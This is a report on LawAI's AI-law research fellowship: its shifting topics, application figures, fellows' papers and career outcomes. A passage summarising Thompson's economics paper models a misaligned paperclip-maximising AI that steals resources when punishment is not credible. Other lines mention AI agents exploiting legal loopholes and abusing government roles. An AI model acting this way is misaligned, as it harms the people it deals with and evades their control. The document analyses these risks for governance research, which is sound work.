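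### Law-following AI, automated governance and international institutions

The law currently regulates the people and companies that build or use an AI agent, but it places no duties on the agent itself. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and three co-authors propose imposing legal duties directly on agents. If a company told an agent to cut costs and the cheapest option was to dump waste illegally, an agent built only to obey would do it, while a law-following agent would refuse. The proposal relies on frontier systems already being able to read laws and reason about them. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this would significantly change who or what can have legal duties, but they compare it to the invention of corporate personhood.

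Christoph Winter, LawAI's director, made a democratic argument for AI agents that follow the law to the European Parliament in July 2025. He argued that laws come from public deliberation, whereas a company chooses its model's values by itself, and that an agent that follows the law can adjust when legislators change it. This is a good reason to prefer law to corporate values, but it is weaker in countries where the public has little say over the law.

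Open questions include which laws an agent should follow and how to test whether it does. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) treats both as part of a wider field, which also uses methods of legal interpretation to guide how AI systems reason, and legal concepts to make them more reliable and trustworthy. An agent can also do harm without breaking any law. O'Keefe and his co-authors expect AI to be better than people at finding loopholes and quicker to exploit them. They would like research on how legislatures could close loopholes faster without violating constitutional limits, which are often meant to slow lawmaking.

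The track's other main subject is automated governance. O'Keefe and his co-authors describe "AI lawyers" that could draft legislation, investigate violations or monitor how officials use AI. They also warn that a system that is not law-following could abuse a government role, and that even a well-behaved one could make the law less intelligible and less responsive to voters. They think people should probably keep some functions, such as judging cases on a final court of appeal. Fellows could study which functions people should keep, or what new checks a legal system needs when its procedures speed up.

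International institutions are the older concern. In 2023, LawAI's predecessor, the Legal Priorities Project, suggested that fellows design an organisation like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, or CERN, which pools research in physics. An inspection agency needs access that states and companies may refuse, and a joint laboratory needs rivals to share their best work. The question has since become more pressing. In October, Uuk (2026) wrote in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the EU had backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The United States opposes international regulation of AI, arguing that it would hold back innovation.

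### How the priorities and wording changed

LawAI has moved from lists of suggested questions to a few standing workstreams. The table compares the topics and stated aims in selected calls.

| Call | Topics | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nine suggestions, mainly on liability, US agencies, free speech and international governance | To mitigate "existential risks" from AI |
| 2024 | Nine themes: liability, existing US powers, First Amendment, international institutions, comparative law, EU law, anticipatory regulation, adaptive regulation, other specific proposals | To address "risks from transformative artificial intelligence" |
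| 2025 US | Institutions and procedures, compute, international regulatory institutions, liability and insurance | Advances in AI that are "beneficial and safe for the public" |
| 2025 Legal Frontiers | AI agents and the rule of law, international regulatory institutions | Advances in AI that are "beneficial and safe for everyone" |
| 2027 Legal Frontiers | Law-following AI, automated governance and the rule of law | "Safety, security, and the rule of law" |

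The research topics have changed less than the words used to describe them. Liability, the powers of US agencies, the major questions doctrine and the First Amendment were all on the 2023 list. Adaptive regulation, a theme in 2024, is now central to the US team's work under the name "radical optionality". The idea is that governments should now build the capacity to understand and respond to AI, and keep their options open while its direction is uncertain.

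The clearest change is on the Legal Frontiers track. According to LawAI, international regulatory institutions were one of the track's two subjects in 2025, and the 2026 listing, *Summer Research Fellowship (Legal Frontiers)*, still included them. In the 2027 call, LawAI replaced them with automated governance. LawAI's research page still lists international institutions as a workstream and omits automated governance, but the newest publication there is from May 2026, so the call is the better guide to current topics. Applicants can still propose an international project if they can show a clear connection to LawAI's priorities.

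LawAI's 2027 standard for projects on all three tracks is "safety, security, and the rule of law". In 2025, and again for the EU track in 2026, it asked for projects that would help make advances in AI "beneficial and safe for the public". In its 2025 calls, LawAI already used the phrase "rule of law" to describe its mission, and the 2027 calls still give "beneficial and safe" as the goal of the whole programme.

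## Applications, published work and careers

LawAI received nearly 5,000 applications for the 2025 summer fellowship, almost eight times as many as the year before. LawAI names some fellows and describes a few projects, but does not say how many fellows it takes.

### Demand for places

The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) gave the 2023 figure in its reply on the EA Forum. The other figures come from LawAI's annual report for 2025.

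| Fellowship | Applications | Compared with the previous summer |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 864 (122 from the US) | – |
| Summer 2024 | 638 | 26% fewer |
| Summer 2025 | 4,971 | 7.8 times as many |
| All seasonal fellowships, 2025 | 6,089 | – |

Applications fell in 2024 even though the earlier deadline suited American students better. Americans sent only 14% of the 2023 applications, so their number could have risen while the total fell. LawAI has not published how many of the 2024 applications came from Americans.

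LawAI's annual report gives two figures for the growth in applications in 2025, "9.5x" and "6.8x", which are not comparable. The first is the total for all seasonal fellowships divided by the 2024 summer figure (6,089 ÷ 638). The second covers only the summer fellowship and is the increase since 2024 as a multiple of the 2024 figure, (4,971 − 638) ÷ 638. The fairest figure is probably 4,971 ÷ 638, or 7.8x, because it compares one summer with another.

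LawAI doesn't explain the other 1,118 applications from 2025. Most were probably for the first winter fellowship, since LawAI closed applications for its Legal Frontiers track on 12 October that year. A few may have been early applications for summer 2026, which LawAI was already advertising. LawAI gives no totals for 2026 or 2027 in its current calls and mentions only a "high volume of submissions" in its general FAQ, *Seasonal Fellowships*.

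These are counts of applications, not people, so anyone who applied to several tracks in 2025 probably appears more than once. But even if every 2025 applicant had applied to all three tracks, there would still have been 1,657 applicants, 2.6 times the 2024 total.

More likely causes are that LawAI opened the fellowship to professionals and academics, raised the pay and advertised widely. LawAI placed the 2025 EU call on a general academic jobs site, and the University of Hamburg's law faculty circulated it in *Summer Reserach Fellowshop (EU Law) 2025* (2025). Applying also takes little effort. In its 2027 EU call, LawAI writes that it "would rather you apply than rule yourself out", because promising candidates often underrate themselves. Encouraging people who doubt their chances is a sensible way to find unusual candidates, but it also attracts many weak applications.

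A large pool can make selection harder. Suppose that 100 strong candidates apply every year and that the first screening judges 90% of both strong and weak applicants correctly. With 638 applications, 90 strong and about 54 weaker candidates would get through, while with 4,971, the same 90 would be joined by about 487 weaker ones, and later interviews would have to rule out far more people. The number of strong candidates and the screening accuracy are invented, and the real pool may well have gained strong candidates as it grew. LawAI says it is excited about the calibre of its applicants, but it hasn't published enough about their qualifications to compare one year with another.

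Time is a constraint too. At five minutes each, the 2025 summer applications would have taken one person about ten working weeks to read.

LawAI calls the fellowship "highly-selective", which is very likely true, but there is no reliable figure for the admission rate. The closest figure for cohort size comes from the 2023 grant, which could pay for seven fellows, but LPP did not say how many it took. LawAI's online profiles of fellows don't show cohort sizes either, because many give no year.

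LawAI's profiles of its fellows show that it admits people with strong records. William Dinneen, a Stanford law student, had already published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and co-founded an AI start-up (LawAI, *William Dinneen*). Jennifer Lee, a fellow on the US track, had worked at the White House and the Department of Commerce (LawAI, *Jennifer Lee*).

### What fellows have written

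In 2024, LawAI said it would put fellows' publishable work on its website. Some papers are internal or private, however, so a project with no published paper did not necessarily fail. Outsiders can judge only the published papers, which are probably better than the average of all fellows' work.

**Misaligned AI and economic incentives.** Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, was a fellow on the Legal Frontiers track. According to LawAI, he argued that budgets and government sanctions can lead misaligned AI agents, whose goals differ from what people want, to act normally. LawAI doesn't explain how budgets do this, but the usual economic reasoning is that a buyer with limited money buys less of something when its price rises, however strange the buyer's goals are. Thompson concluded that technical and institutional alignment are substitutes, so better institutions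 could partly make up for failures to give AI the right goals.

Thompson (2025) sets out the part about sanctions in a closely related paper, *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*. In the paper's example, an AI cares only about making paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it, and if it steals, humans decide whether to punish it. The AI prefers unpunished theft to trade, and trade to punished theft.

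Suppose that humans would lose 6 units from theft and 4 from punishing it. They will punish, and the AI, which can predict this, will buy the zinc. If they would lose 9 from punishing, the threat is not credible and the AI will steal the zinc. The result depends on whether humans would lose less from punishing theft than from the theft itself, and the AI's goals don't need to change.

Thompson then removes this protection and looks for others. If humans can move between rival AIs, each AI has a reason not to take too much, because its victims would leave. A patient AI that controls everything still gains from leaving people enough to keep producing. Even an AI with no long-term stake in humanity can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so people could refuse to produce more than they need to survive until it pays in advance. Thompson takes this last idea from research on banditry in precolonial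 west central Africa. Humanity does worse at each step, but in his model the worst outcome requires an AI that thinks only about the short term and that humans can't punish or escape.

Thompson's argument is probably weakest on the value of human work. A ruler who depends on taxes wants productive subjects, but an AI that could make everything more cheaply with machines would lose little if people stopped working, and it might want their land and energy. The argument is more convincing for AI agents that still need to trade with people. It is unclear how much of the paper comes from the fellowship, since Thompson thanks LawAI's Cullen O'Keefe for comments but credits the Institute for Humane Studies for its support.

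The clearest example of public work from the fellowship is an article by Julius Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School who was a Legal Frontiers fellow in 2025. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) examines bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois that would make frontier developers publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. It appeared in September in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, and LawAI lists it among the team's featured publications for the year.

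The bills let developers black out trade secrets. Hattingh points out that almost any valuable and confidential information can count as a trade secret, including how a developer tests whether its model is dangerous. A developer could therefore comply fully and still publish a plan that nobody can assess. It could also make doubtful claims of secrecy, since none of the bills gave the state a procedure for contesting such claims.

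Hattingh worries that a generous exemption now would make stricter disclosure laws harder to defend against constitutional challenges later. Trade secrets are property, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court protected information the company had submitted while the government was promising confidentiality, but not information it submitted after that promise had ended. Hattingh fears the exemption would give AI developers a similar expectation of secrecy.

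Hattingh proposes that developers should not be able to withhold trade secrets that the public needs to understand catastrophic risks, and that state attorneys general should be able to challenge developers' redactions. There is little sign that legislators took up the first idea. In a follow-up for LawAI, *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (2026), Hattingh notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act exempt trade secrets. The follow-up is mainly about a different California law, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged that law. Hattingh doubts that such a general summary would reveal real secrets, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already published theirs.

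**Liability for AI firms.** Thomas Dorsey, a US fellow, researched "partial liability and incentive alignment for A.I. firms", according to LawAI's *Thomas Dorsey*. Dorsey was studying for a law degree and a philosophy doctorate at Harvard and Oxford. LawAI doesn't summarise the argument, and there appears to be no published paper.

Ben Gil Friedman, another 2025 fellow, published a detailed proposal on a similar subject, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025). To address the problem of judgment-proof developers, it would make the other frontier companies pay whatever the responsible one can't, with larger shares for riskier companies. If a company that could pay $300 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, its competitors would owe the remaining $700 billion, and one that accounted for a fifth of their combined risk would pay $140 billion. Friedman based the proposal on state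 guaranty associations, through which American insurers cover the claims of a member that fails.

The aim is to give companies a reason to watch each other and share safety techniques. One objection is that a company might take more risks if its competitors have to cover part of the damage. Friedman's main answer is that competitors would pay only once the responsible company had run out of money. Friedman also argues that companies already leave the excess to their victims, who have much less influence over them than competitors would. A harder problem may be that companies can't easily monitor rivals whose safety methods are trade secrets, which connects Friedman's proposal to Hattingh's. The whole industry might also struggle to pay for a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, which cost the United States $16 trillion according to an estimate Friedman cites. The article, also in Lawfare, draws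 on a longer paper, and Friedman doesn't say whether either was the fellowship project.

Less of the EU track's work is publicly documented, perhaps because its fellows can join staff projects such as the commentary on the AI Act, which has LawAI editors and about a dozen outside contributors. The closest thing to a named project is Hannes Bastians's research on using the AI Act to regulate online platforms. LawAI mentioned this research in an early version of its page about him, written while he was a fellow, but called it only "recent", so he may have done it before he arrived.

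### Where fellows went next

The best-documented destination for former fellows is LawAI itself. Alexandra Jumper, from the US track, and Madalina Nicolai, from the EU track, both became research scholars there. So did Bastians, according to the current version of LawAI's *Hannes Bastians*. LawAI's *Maarten Herbosch* describes Herbosch as an EU fellow, and the annual report lists him as a senior research scholar. At least four of the eleven research scholars and senior research scholars in that report had therefore been fellows.

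This is a substantial result for an organisation that once struggled to fill its senior research posts. LawAI can watch fellows work for a summer before offering them a job, and it tells applicants that the fellowship can be a "stepping stone" to one.

The new staff already had professional experience, however. Jumper had clerked for two federal judges and advised the State Department on law. She has since co-written a LawAI report on how the government could bring in technical experts during an AI-related security crisis. Nicolai had worked on digital policy in Brussels and held a fellowship at another AI think tank. Herbosch was already an assistant professor at KU Leuven in Belgium. Some of them would probably have worked on AI law without the fellowship, though perhaps not at LawAI.

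Thompson was already an assistant professor at Mississippi during the fellowship, according to LawAI's *Henry Thompson*, and he still is, according to AI Frontiers' *Henry Thompson*. He has continued to work on AI, and in August 2026 he published an article about how cheaper legal work could burden the courts and make precedent change faster. If the fellowship aims to interest established academics in AI, his continued work counts in its favour, although he may already have been interested.

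In its annual report, LawAI counts one former summer fellow among five people who had joined or were about to join the European AI Office. The fellow was due to start in 2026, but there is no later confirmation that they did. The other four were former research scholars, two of whom started in 2025 and two of whom had accepted offers for 2026. LawAI does not name any of the five. The research scholars had held staff jobs at LawAI, so their moves are weak evidence of where the fellowship leads unless they had also been fellows.

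In its 2027 Legal Frontiers call, LawAI also says that fellows have gone to the US Department of Commerce, the UK AI Security Institute, AI companies, academia and think tanks. It gives no names, dates or numbers for most of these destinations, so the list doesn't show what a typical fellow should expect.

### Satisfaction and effect

Fellows on the EU track in 2025 gave an average score of 9.6, presumably out of ten, when LawAI asked how likely they were to recommend the programme. The summary of LawAI's annual report doesn't include the number of respondents, and five fellows could produce this average with three tens and two nines. LawAI published no scores for the other two tracks, so it may have picked the best one. The score still reflects well on the EU track, since several unhappy fellows in a small group would have lowered it.

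The testimonials are less informative because LawAI chose them. The most useful is from Hattingh, who gave his name and said he was "quite confident" the fellowship had changed his "career trajectory". He later wrote an article for LawAI, which is consistent with this.

LawAI justifies the programme by citing a shortage of people who understand both law and advanced AI. It notes that Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher €190 million, more than the annual budget of the European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute or their American counterpart. Public bodies can't match such offers, so a programme that trains lawyers who are willing to work for them could be valuable even if only a few fellows do.

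This is a reasonable argument, but it depends on the fellowship changing what people do. LawAI selects applicants partly for their ability and interest in AI policy, and such people tend to do well in the field with or without a fellowship. LawAI has not published a comparison with rejected applicants. The most useful comparison would be with those who narrowly missed out after the final interview. If fellows were much more likely than these finalists to be working on AI law two or three years later, the fellowship would probably deserve some of the credit.
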